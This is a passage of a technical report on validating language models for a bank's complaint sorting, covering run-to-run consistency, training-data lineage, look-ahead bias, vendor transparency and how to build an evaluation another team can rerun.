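The largest study of repetition in finance is Wang and Wang's *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models* (2025). They ran three OpenAI models 50 times over 50 days on five kinds of task and collected more than 3.4 million outputs. The task closest to sorting complaints was deciding whether a sentence in a company's annual report was forward-looking. Giving the same answer in all 50 runs is much harder than agreeing three times, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini each did so for over 92% of sentences.

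Wang and Wang also report Fleiss' kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_{\text{observed}} - P_{\text{chance}}}{1 - P_{\text{chance}}}$$

If the complaints model escalates about 10% of complaints, two runs that chose labels at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). With the thirty borderline complaints above, two real runs would agree on about 98.6% of complaints. Kappa is then (0.986 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.92. In the study, kappa was above 0.93 for forward-looking sentences and between 0.86 and 0.91 for sorting Federal Reserve statements into several categories. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo was more consistent than GPT-4o mini on the Federal Reserve statements, while GPT-4o was the most consistent at predicting earnings.

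All three models are now old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones. Newer models may still, however, give consistent labels to sentences whose tone human experts disagree about. On such sentences, the three models' labels matched from run to run 96.8% to 98.3% of the time. A stable label therefore doesn't mean that a case is clear-cut, because a complaint that would divide two careful reviewers can get the same label in every run.

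Researchers disagree about how much the remaining variation matters. Wang and Wang simulated regressions that used the length of model-written summaries, and 97.35% of the conclusions about statistical significance were correct. Alex Kim found that measures from a single run can produce unstable coefficients and spurious significance. Wang and Wang's simulation covered only one kind of measure, so it seems safer to heed Kim's warning for untested measures.

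An average score can stay steady while individual decisions change, as happened in the tests of server load. In *QuantEval* (2026), a set of finance tests, the standard deviation of scores for question answering and reasoning was less than half a percentage point across three runs, but this doesn't show how many individual answers changed. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes two runs in which GPT-5.4 chose research records for a literature review. The runs kept similar numbers of records and had similar accuracy, but they disagreed on 94 of 1,131 records, or 8.3%. Of the 316 records that belonged in the review, 29 were kept in only one run. If those had been serious customer complaints, a bank would have caught or missed 29 of them depending on which run it used.

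### When the decision repeats but the work does not

Khatchadourian's replay study covers 2,957 runs of AI agents on two invented tasks, checking suspicious transactions and resolving errors in financial data. In the data-error task, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in every run on 84% of cases. It called its tools in the same order every time on only 26% of cases, and the set of tools it used changed on 44%. On three transaction cases, by contrast, GPT-OSS 20B called the same tools in the same order but reached different decisions.

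These percentages describe the saved records well, but they can't be used to rank the models. Local models ran eight times per case and hosted ones three times, so the local models were less likely to give the same answer on every run. A validator can correct for this by scoring each case as the share of all possible sets of three runs in which the answers agree. If eight runs split seven to one, 35 of the 56 possible sets agree, so the case scores 0.625 instead of zero.

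The faulty parser described earlier is a more serious problem. Its default label for data errors was "quarantine", the same decision recorded in all three runs of the negative-price case, so the agreement there may have come from the parser. One Granite configuration scored 100% on tool calls because it never called a tool. The logs also didn't consistently keep each call's inputs and results, so two runs that looked up different customers could look identical.

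A later set of experiments by Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, did save the inputs and results. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each ran three times on 100 invented cases, and 570 of the 600 runs produced usable comparisons. The scores are the average share of runs that gave the most common result:

| What the runs had in common | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
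| Tool names, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tool names, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

With three runs, this score can't fall below 33%, even if every run is different, so 45% is only 12 points above the minimum. Some of the differences were only in wording, but others changed the information the agent had. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and always decided to escalate. But in one run it searched the past fixes with a slightly different phrase and found nothing, while in the other two it found a record of 50 earlier cases.

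### What agreement scores miss

Records of a model's tool calls can agree perfectly even when they are incomplete. For *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian ran two small local models 48 times and then deleted tool calls from the saved records. Agreement stayed at 100% because the same calls were missing each time. Checking for the names of required tools caught only half of the damaged records. Comparing the records with a separate log, written as each tool finished, caught all of them. A bank that wants to rely on agreement between tool calls therefore needs a second record of those calls.

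Averages can also hide changes. In the older records for Qwen 2.5 7B, average agreement was 99.625% for both decisions and tool calls, but in one case only the calls changed, and in another only the decision did. The validator needs the results for each case as well as the averages.

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) notes that methods based on agreement also can't detect answers that are consistent but incorrect. *DFAH-Bench* gives an example in which two AI systems judged whether written rules allowed proposed banking actions. The more consistent system repeated its verdicts 98.7% of the time, but only 54.5% of its verdicts matched the rules. The other repeated its verdicts 93.1% of the time, and 82.6% matched the rules. The more consistent system was wrong in all three runs on 46 situations, compared with nine for the other.

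### Should the goal be identical answers?

Khatchadourian and Franco argue that repeated runs should produce identical outputs. They write that regulators "demand proof" of this, and that an auditor may reject a system over small edits. This overstates the rules. They cite guidance from the Financial Stability Board, an international body, which asks for "consistent and traceable decision-making". A bank could achieve that with the same decision in different words. The US, UK and Canadian guidance for banks doesn't require identical text either. Khatchadourian takes a softer position in the replay study, accepting that an agent may have several reasonable ways to handle the same case.

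The practical arguments for exact repetition are stronger. If a system always gives identical output for the same input, an engineer can change one part, rerun the tests and attribute any difference to that change. An auditor can also check a stored answer without deciding whether two wordings mean the same thing.

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue the opposing case, that forcing a single answer hides the model's uncertainty. They want testers to study the whole range of possible answers. Most relevant for a bank, they report that rare but dangerous outputs can stay hidden in a single deterministic run and appear only when the tester samples repeatedly and varies the prompt. They also found that models that looked fully reliable on a standard prompt often failed when the wording changed.

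Joshi and colleagues distinguish three goals. Bitwise determinism requires identical output, distributional reproducibility requires each answer to keep appearing at about the same rate, and semantic stability requires only that the meaning or outcome stay the same. They prefer the last two for most purposes, but concede that bitwise determinism is extremely valuable for debugging, checking software changes and some scientific audits.

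The two sides disagree less than their language suggests, because exact repetition doesn't require greedy decoding. A bank that runs the model on its own server, with a working deterministic mode, can submit the same complaint with 100 different recorded seeds, see the range of answers, and repeat any one of them exactly. The findings in *Stochastic CHAOS* are a good reason not to judge a model by one greedy answer, but a much weaker reason to avoid deterministic software.

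The test should use the same sampling settings as the live system, whatever the software. If the live system samples and the validator uses greedy decoding, a complaint with a 62% chance of being correctly escalated will pass every test, but the live system will still send it to the wrong queue 38% of the time.

### Measuring the range of answers

Garcia-Lorite and Merino set out a method for measuring the range. The tester fixes the prompt, model and settings, sends the same request many times in separate sessions, converts each reply to a label and calculates each label's share. The tester then changes something, such as the wording or a fact about the customer, and repeats the process. Total variation distance measures how far the shares have moved:

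$$D_{\text{TV}}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of label $i$ before and after the change. If a new prompt cuts the share of "escalate" answers on a complaint from 64% to 40%, the share of "do not escalate" rises from 36% to 60%. The distance is half of 0.24 + 0.24, or 0.24, so 24% of the answers would have to change to turn one set of shares into the other.

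They also use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both sets of shares with their midpoint, $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$D_{\text{JS}}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

Both measures range from zero, when the shares are identical, to one, when the sets have no answers in common. In the example, the midpoint shares are 52% and 48%, and the divergence is about 0.04. For a system with two labels, total variation is easier to explain to a committee.

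Even if nothing has changed, two samples of 50 runs from the 64% complaint will differ by chance, with a total variation distance of about 0.08 on average. The bank should compare any result with the distance between two samples taken under the same conditions. A large distance may also mean that the new prompt has corrected a mistake. If the bank knows which answer is harmful, it can track that answer's share and multiply it by the cost to get the expected loss. For example, a 5% chance of missing a $20,000 pension theft is an expected loss of $1,000.

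Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to classify the risk of a borrower with an income of €60,000 and debt payments of €24,000. The ratio is 40%, which is medium risk under the rules in the prompt. They worded the question in five ways, with 100 runs of each at three temperatures. The share of wrong "high risk" answers depended strongly on the wording, even though the facts and rules stayed the same. Asking the model to review the ratio didn't solve the problem and sometimes made it worse. The error rates may not apply to larger models or lower temperatures, since the model was small and the lowest temperature was 0.8, but the results are a good reason to test several wordings of a prompt.

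The method's main drawback is the number of requests it needs. Running 1,000 complaints a hundred times under each of five wordings would take 500,000 requests. The bank could reserve the method for serious and borderline complaints. The method also can't cover every wording a customer might use, so stable results on the tested wordings don't guarantee stable results on others.

### Replaying a past decision and predicting the next one

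If a customer asks in May why the bank didn't escalate a complaint in December, the best evidence is the saved record of that decision. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether a reviewer can reconstruct the decision from the records alone, including the inputs, retrieved documents, tool calls, output and any action by staff. Their survey of AI trading agents found no study that recorded everything needed.

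If the bank still has access to the same model, a replay can add to the record. The bank should compare the exact text if the system is supposed to be deterministic. Otherwise it should compare decisions and tool calls, using the saved tool responses. To test whether a sentence in the complaint affected the answer, the bank can also rerun the complaint without it, though a fair comparison needs many runs with the sentence and many without.

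A manager deciding whether to keep using the sorter needs to know how it will treat future complaints. Replaying one old decision is of little use for that. The manager needs repeated runs over a representative set of complaints, and the measure depends on the question:

| Question | What to run | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Can the bank repeat a past decision exactly? | A controlled replay with the saved inputs and settings | Whether the text, decision and tool calls match |
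| Which complaints get unstable answers? | The same number of runs on every complaint | Case unanimity, with the number of runs |
| How often will the model miss a particular kind of serious complaint? | Many runs on many examples of that kind | The share missed, with its upper bound |
| Has a new prompt or model version changed the answers? | Equal samples before and after the change | Total variation distance, compared with the distance that chance produces |

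For the customer in May, the saved record might show that the model answered "do not escalate". If the bank then runs the same complaint 100 times and gets "escalate" 64 times, the record is still accurate, but another run would probably have sent the complaint to a specialist. The bank should also check other complaints where the answers were as evenly split.

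## Tracing what the model was trained on

Running the sorter a hundred times on one complaint shows how much its answers vary, but not where those answers come from. Suppose the complaint describes a payment fault that newspapers reported a few months later. If the vendor trained the model on those reports, the model may escalate the complaint because of them, and it won't have similar reports to draw on when the next fault appears. To check for this, the validator needs the training lineage, which is the documented history of a model's data, base model, training stages and later changes.

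### What a complete lineage contains

Developers build a language model in stages, starting with pretraining, which produces the base model. They then train it on examples of instructions with good answers, and usually on tasks where a scoring rule rewards better answers. Along the way they save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters at one point in training. Each stage has its own data, so a record that covers only the pretraining data is incomplete.

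| Part of the lineage | What the record should contain | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Web pages, licensed text, users' data, and text written by contractors or other models, with the amount of each | Vendor |
| Dates and filters | Earliest and latest text in each source, and the rules for removing text | Vendor |
| Base model | Exact version, and any other model whose output the developer used for training | Vendor |
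| Training stages | Order, purpose and data of each stage, with checkpoints | Vendor |
| Changes after release | New weights, compression, new safety filters | Vendor |
| Fine-tuning | Every example and label, the settings and the starting version | Bank |
| Prompts and retrieved documents | Every version, with the dates of use | Bank |

The bank has no excuse for gaps in the last two rows. If it fine-tunes the sorter on 5,000 past complaints, it should keep the file, the names of the people who labelled it and the complaints policy they followed. If the policy changed in March 2026 to require staff to escalate every complaint about a power of attorney, examples from before March would train the model on the old rule. With these records, a validator could find those examples in minutes.

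A vendor may give two different cutoff dates for the same model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave January 2025 as the "reliable" knowledge cutoff but July 2025 as the end of the training data. Users can use the first date to judge how recent a fact they can ask about, but a validator who wants complaints from after training needs the second. If the model can search the web or retrieve recent documents, neither date limits what it can use.

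### What the validator can do with it

Data lineage helps a validator judge whether the training data suit the use more directly than output testing does. If a bank receives a fifth of its complaints in Spanish and the vendor reports that nearly all the training text was English, the validator should test many more Spanish complaints. Filtering also affects whether the data suit the use. A developer that removed web pages containing swearing may also have removed much of the writing that resembles an angry customer's letter.

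Lineage also helps the bank look for contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. The bank can search its own fine-tuning file for the 1,000 test complaints. It can't search the vendor's data, which may include some of them because the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began publishing customers' complaint narratives in 2015. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose and found that none adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

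Tracing can also identify systems that could fail together. Suppose the bank adds a second language model to recheck everything the sorter marks "do not escalate". If each model independently misses 5% of serious complaints, both miss only 0.25%. If both come from the same base model and miss the same complaints, the second check catches none of them and the bank still misses 5%. The true figure probably lies in between, and the bank can measure it by counting the serious complaints that both models miss. But products from different vendors can share a base model without the buyer knowing. According to the summary page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), six developers, including OpenAI and Google, scored nothing on basic model information, which includes what other models a model derives from.

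### Look-ahead bias

Look-ahead bias arises when a tester asks a model to predict an event and the model already contains information about the outcome. For example, a model asked to predict 2023 stock prices may have been trained on those prices.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, give a formal definition. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters after training on all the text, and let $\theta_t$ be the parameters that the same training would have produced from text available up to date $t$. For a question $Q_t$ asked as of that date, the tester wants the answer from $\theta_t$ but has only the model with $\theta$. If $\delta$ is the answer a model gives, look-ahead bias is present when

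$$\delta_{\theta_t}(Q_t) \neq \delta_{\theta}(Q_t)$$

A validator can't tell from a correct answer alone whether it came from skill or memory. A wrong answer is no easier to interpret, because the model may be imitating what forecasters expected at the time.

To find out how much GPT-4o had memorized, Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked it for economic and market figures from January 1990 onwards, usually giving it only the series name and the date. The model's training data ended in October 2023. In a separate test, they showed it a day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* and asked for the date.

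| What the model had to give | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 closing level, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Direction of the S&P 500's daily move | 80.6% correct | 45.7% correct |
| Whether unemployment was above 4% | 99.3% correct | 52.9% correct |
| Year of the headlines | 98.5% correct | 28.8% correct |

The first row exaggerates the change, because anyone without recent prices would misjudge a rising market. When the researchers supplied the closing levels for the previous two days, the average error was small in both periods, at 0.50% and 0.64%, but simply repeating the previous day's level is nearly right on most days. Predicting the direction of the move is a better test, and accuracy on that still fell from 81% to 54%.

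Telling GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 didn't work. When the researchers asked whether quarterly GDP growth exceeded 2.5%, it was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before that cutoff and 98.0% for quarters after it. Past the model's real training cutoff, accuracy was 40%, though on no more than six quarters. The near-identical scores before and after 2010 are much stronger evidence than the 40% that the model was still using later information.

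Hiding names was also unreliable. GPT-4o identified the company, quarter and year of an earnings call by the furniture maker Ethan Allen after names, numbers, places and dates had been removed. It recognized more than 85% of the calls from each of seven large technology companies. A bank that deletes product names from its old complaints therefore can't assume that the model is unable to connect those complaints with later news.

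How accurately models recall their training data varies by model and subject. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 recalled unemployment and consumer-price figures fairly accurately as far back as the Second World War but missed many of the swings in GDP. Its GDP figures blended the first published estimates with later revisions, regardless of which the researchers asked for. Inexact recall like this is harder to notice than exact recall and can still bias a test.

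The closest parallel to a bank's position is *ChatMacro*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) collected ChatGPT's inflation forecasts in real time, before anyone knew the outcome. These were largely inaccurate and out of date, whereas its forecasts for a simulated past were about as good as standard benchmarks. A validator who had run only the simulation would have approved a model that forecast poorly in real time.

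A model can also memorize data without relying on it. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) describes a forecasting system built on the model gpt-6-luna. Given undated economic data, the model could estimate the University of Michigan's consumer confidence index to within 2.2 points on average. If the forecasts relied on that ability, the system should have done best in the months the model recalled best. Instead, among the largest monthly moves, it beat a forecast of "no change" by 1.63 points in months the model couldn't recall and by only 0.17 in months it could.

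Lopez-Lira and colleagues would object that a recall test gives only a lower bound on what a model has memorized, since a different prompt might bring out more. A validator therefore can't treat a clean result as proof that the model hasn't memorized the data. The test is still useful because it takes little effort to run and will sometimes show that memorization is a serious problem.

### Models that stop at a known date

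The cleanest way to avoid look-ahead bias is to train a model only on text from before the events in the test. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents ChronoGPT-Instruct, which includes a version trained only on text available up to 1999. That version's performance on later events gives a conservative benchmark. If an ordinary model of similar size does much better on the same test, look-ahead bias may explain part of the gap.

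Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained larger models of this kind, with up to four billion parameters, on up to a trillion tokens of dated web text. They fed in the text in date order and saved a checkpoint after each year's text from 2013 to 2024. They also removed later events from the fine-tuning examples, because those events could have reintroduced the bias.

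In Kelly and colleagues' tests, the 2024 model averaged 58.1% on seven tests of reasoning and language, compared with 69.2% for Google's Gemma 3 model of the same size and 58.5% for a Gemma model a quarter of the size. These results are less encouraging than their conclusion that avoiding look-ahead bias sacrifices very little performance. A bank would give up a lot of ability by using such a model in production, so the model is mainly useful for measurement.

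The financial test was more favourable. The researchers used each December's model to turn the next year's company news into numbers, and built share portfolios from those numbers. The portfolios had a Sharpe ratio (average return per unit of volatility) of roughly 1.0 to 1.5. Versions of the model that were also trained on later text performed about the same. Knowledge of the future therefore seems to have added little in this task, though the researchers used only one news service and never asked the models for a forecast in words. The size of the bias depends on the task, so a validator has to measure it.

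A stated cutoff is itself a claim that a tester can check. *DatedGPT* (2026) uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

The perplexity pattern reversed at each DatedGPT model's cutoff, as it should if the training data ended there. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) reports a similar check on Llama 3.3 70B, using a measure of how likely the model is to have memorized an outcome. The measure fell almost to zero in the year after the model's December 2023 cutoff. Calculating perplexity requires the probability of every token in the text, which a hosted service may not supply. A bank that can't get these probabilities can ask the model about dated public events and see when its answers stop being right.

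### Complaints from before and after the cutoff

Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would differ if the analyst knew what happened next. That knowledge generally wouldn't change a date or an amount extracted from a letter, but it would change a judgement about whether something is important or risky, such as whether to escalate a complaint.

Suppose the vendor says the sorter's training data end on May 31, 2026. Of the 1,000 test complaints, 600 arrived by then and 400 afterwards. The sorter gets 570 of the earlier ones right (95%) and 360 of the later ones (90%), which gives the overall 93%. But every complaint it handles in production will be new to it, so 90% is the better estimate of how it will perform. With 400 complaints, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, so the bank can no longer be confident that the sorter meets its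 90% requirement.

The five-point gap is about 2.9 standard errors, too large to put down to chance. The cause could be that the later complaints are harder, perhaps because the bank launched a confusing new product in June. The validator can check this by testing an older model on both groups. Its training data must end before any of the complaints. If it scores 91% on each group, harder complaints probably don't explain the gap.

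Hindsight can also enter through the labels. The bank's staff finished labelling in November 2026, when they may have known that a February complaint about an odd-looking balance had turned out to involve fraud. If they labelled it "escalate" because of that knowledge, a model with the same hindsight would score higher on the test. Labellers should see only what was on file on the day the complaint arrived.

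Testing only on later complaints avoids most of these problems but leaves a small sample. If 40 of the 100 serious complaints arrived after the cutoff and the model catches all 40, the true miss rate could still be as high as 7%. The next version of the model will also have a later cutoff, so testing it will require newer complaints. Economists have the same problem, and some have turned to live tests. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) evaluates models on economic indicators before their official release, so no model can have memorized them. A bank can do the same by recording the sorter's decision on each new complaint before a specialist reads it.

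### What vendors disclose

Wan and colleagues scored each developer on 100 items, and the average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Some of that fall reflects a stricter test, since 55 of the items were new and only nine were unchanged. The stricter test less easily explains the low scores on the 34 items that cover the data, computing power and methods behind a model. The average score on those items was 9.2. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored three or less, and Mistral and Midjourney scored zero.

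IBM scored 95 overall, so a commercial developer can disclose nearly everything on the list. A bank that cares about lineage has a reason to consider IBM's models, as long as they also do well on its complaints. The list also makes a good questionnaire for other vendors if the bank adds a question about the date on which the training data end, which none of the 34 definitions mentions.

The model cards or system cards that developers publish with their models tend to list the kinds of training data but not the amounts. Anthropic's card for Claude 4, from May 2025, listed public web pages up to March 2025, data from third parties and paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and text generated by models. A validator can use the March 2025 cutoff to choose test complaints by date, but the card gives far too little detail to judge whether the data suit a bank.

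The EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries, and WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* confirms that developers must use the template. They have to list their main data sources and the latest date on which they collected data, which helps validators check for look-ahead bias. The template's size categories are very broad, with one running from a billion to ten trillion tokens.

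The duty began on August 2, 2025. AI Tech Connect's *What activates on 2 August 2026* explains that the Commission could not enforce it until a year later, when its AI Office gained powers to demand documents and evaluate models. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. A bank using an older model may therefore find no summary, which does not necessarily mean the vendor is breaking the law.

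California has required summaries of training data since January 2026. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that both laws leave hidden the practices, standards and reasoning that shape the data. This criticism is important for validation because a list of websites doesn't show which of their pages a filter removed, or why.

In a March 2024 report on AI in finance, the US Treasury suggested a "nutrition label" for vendors' generative AI, covering what data went into a model, where they came from and how the vendor uses the data that customers submit. *Do banks need a nutrition label for their AI model data?* (Crosman, 2026) reported in September that a version from the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, was starting to catch on. A common label would save each bank from writing its own questionnaire, and banks would have more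 bargaining power if many asked for the same label. Unless someone checks the label, though, banks are still relying on what the vendor tells them.

Downloadable weights don't show what a model was trained on either. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish weights but scored 32 and 26 on the transparency index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

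A few developers publish everything. Mozilla points to a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. Kelly and colleagues released their data, code and yearly checkpoints, and the Allen Institute for AI does the same for its OLMo models. A validator can search the training data of these models for a test complaint instead of asking the vendor. In 2025 the institute also released OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data.

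### Checking a vendor's account

A bank that suspects a vendor's model is a fine-tuned copy of an open model, and not built from scratch as the vendor claims, can test this through the model's ordinary interface. In 2025, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena sent the same prompts to pairs of models and counted how often both chose the same next token. If two models agree much more often than unrelated models do, one probably derives from the other. Across more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the pairs they flagged were related, and they found 80% to 90% of the related pairs. The largest of those models had four billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the biggest hosted ones. The bank also needs access to the suspected parent model.

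The evidence is stronger when the tester has the weights of both models. A model's weights start as random numbers, and traces of those numbers survive fine-tuning. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues used these traces in 2025 to compare 21 open models and correctly identified every pair that shared a starting point. A vendor that keeps its weights secret would have to run this test itself or let an auditor do it.

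Researchers have proposed proofs of training to show what data a model was trained on. In the version that Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced in 2021, the developer saves regular checkpoints, along with the order of the data and the training settings. An auditor repeats a few stretches of the training, each from a checkpoint, and checks whether the result is close to the next saved checkpoint. The auditor can't require an exact match because rounding differs between machines. Later researchers, including some of the same team, showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this tolerance to forge a record.

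Srivastava, Arora and Boneh removed the tolerance in 2024. In their method, the developer trains at higher precision than necessary, rounds the results and logs the rounding decisions that could go either way, so that an auditor with a different GPU can round the same way. They reproduced training exactly across three types of GPU, on models no larger than GPT-2's 117 million parameters. Another check, by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud in 2023, relies on a model predicting text unusually well just after training on it. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the data the developer says came last, the training record is probably false.

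All these audits require someone to see the training data, which most vendors refuse to allow. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing mathematically that a computation was done correctly, while revealing nothing else about the inputs. But producing these proofs is very slow. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with ten million parameters. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and language models are thousands of times larger. Even a valid proof only ties the model to a particular set of files. Someone still has to confirm that the files contain what the vendor says and include nothing from after the cutoff.

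The most direct check is to train the model again and compare the results. This requires all the data in their original order, the code, the settings, the seeds, and matching hardware and software. No bank has these for a frontier model, and none could afford the attempt. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took 30.8 million GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $62 million for one run of a model that is now well behind the frontier. Meta's systems also had 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of that training, and an exact repetition would have to restart from the same points in the data.

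A validator can realistically repeat the bank's own fine-tuning. If the bank fine-tuned a downloaded model on 5,000 complaints, repeating the work would probably take hours on rented GPUs. With deterministic software and the same hardware, the new weights should match the old ones exactly. If the weights differ, the validator can run both versions on the 1,000 test complaints and examine those where the outputs differ. If the bank used the vendor's fine-tuning service, it can submit the same training file again, as long as the vendor still offers the starting model.

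## Building a test that another team can rerun

A bank needs its own test of how well a model sorts its complaints, because even a complete account of the model's training wouldn't show this. The test's records must be good enough for a second team to repeat it. Working in a fixed order, the bank defines the use and the serious errors, samples real complaints, has at least two people label them, and fixes the prompt and scoring rule. It then freezes every version, runs the test, files the record where colleagues can find it, and gives it to the second team.

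### Why a public score is a poor substitute

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, and vendors publish their models' scores on dozens of them. Most benchmarks test something far from a bank's work. ARC-Challenge, which is widely used, consists of school science questions. A model that answers these correctly may still miss a stolen pension mentioned in the fourth paragraph of a letter about a late statement. The model's training data may also have included the benchmark questions.

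Many benchmarks are also saturated: the best models all score so highly that a buyer learns little from the differences between them. Small gaps can also be due to chance. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), gives the example of two models that answer 83 and 87 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for the lower score runs from 74% to 89%, so the higher-scoring model may be no better than the other.

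Outsiders often can't check the scores either. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 213 published results for OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 202 omitted the temperature, the maximum output length or both. Some of these omissions may be justified, since many reasoning models don't accept a temperature, but a good record would state that. The problem extends to other models. On EvalEval, a website that collects published results, 78% of the results leave out at least one setup item. Scores diverged in 475 of the 2,761 groups where EvalEval could compare different setups of the same test.

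### Defining the use and the costly errors

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and similar bodies, advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they run any tests. For the sorter, the definition might be "decides from the letter alone whether the complaints policy requires a specialist to read it". The bank should also list what the test leaves out, such as transcripts of phone calls.

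Next, the bank identifies the error that matters most, which is missing a serious complaint. A sorter that escalated nothing would score 90%, so the bank needs a separate minimum for the share of serious complaints caught. It also has to decide whether its 90% requirement applies to the measured accuracy or to the lower end of the confidence interval. A model can meet the first requirement and fail the second, so the bank should choose before it sees any results. The International Network also recommends approving a draft of the report, with the results left blank, before testing starts.

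That guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing tests and doesn't cover building new ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted a framework closer to a bank's needs. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes its four-stage method for organizations that build their own assessments. The comment period ended on October 6, 2026.

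### Choosing and labelling the complaints

The simplest sample is a random draw from recent complaints. To make sure it covers every kind, the bank can divide the complaints into groups and draw from each. If the complaints have no product codes, Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. Software can then cluster the complaints by subject.

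The bank shouldn't correct the spelling or spacing in customers' letters before testing the model on them. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. They tried several spelling and spacing changes, such as typing errors and split words. On average, the most damaging of these lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. Both models are now old, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so a current model may lose less accuracy. But customers do make these mistakes, and a test on corrected letters wouldn't show how much they affect the model's accuracy.

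At least two people should label each complaint separately, working from the written policy and without seeing the model's answer. A third person settles disagreements. The bank should keep the original labels as well as the final ones, because the original labels show which complaints careful readers disagree on.

Mistakes in the labels usually make a good model look worse. If the model's true accuracy is $a$ and a share $e$ of the labels are wrong, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, then

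$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If a model's true accuracy is 95% and 3% of the test's labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 92.3%. The model loses points whenever it is right and the label is wrong, and gains a few when both are wrong in the same way. Wrong labels also distort other measures. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Rabanser and colleagues report that after they removed known grading errors from a customer-service benchmark, nearly all the AI agents they had tested scored better at predicting their own failures than they had on the faulty version.

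### Fixing the prompt

A test score reflects both the model and the prompt, so changing the prompt can change the score even if the task stays the same. In *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of Finnish-language tests, average accuracy on one reading task ranged from about 37% to 57% depending on the wording of the prompt. On many other tasks, different wordings gave similar scores, so a tester can't assume either a large effect or a small one. Older models could be even more sensitive to the prompt. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites an earlier finding that small formatting changes moved one Llama 2 model's accuracy by up to 76 points.

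The most extreme recent example comes from *Augur* (2026), which describes a system for rehearsing how people will react to a product or policy change. The system's builders gave a fine-tuned model the same 11 cases with two prompts. The model got eight right (73%) with the prompt the live system uses, but none with a general instruction, because it answered with actions such as "rollback" that weren't among the five permitted labels. Eleven cases are too few to measure accuracy, but chance can't explain a drop this large. Fine-tuning had made the model more dependent on the exact prompt, because the model had learned the output format along with the task.

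The bank should therefore test with the prompt it will use in production, and then try a few reasonable alternatives to see how much depends on the wording. Romanou and colleagues offer a way to express the result. They score each answer as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and split the variance of the scores into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

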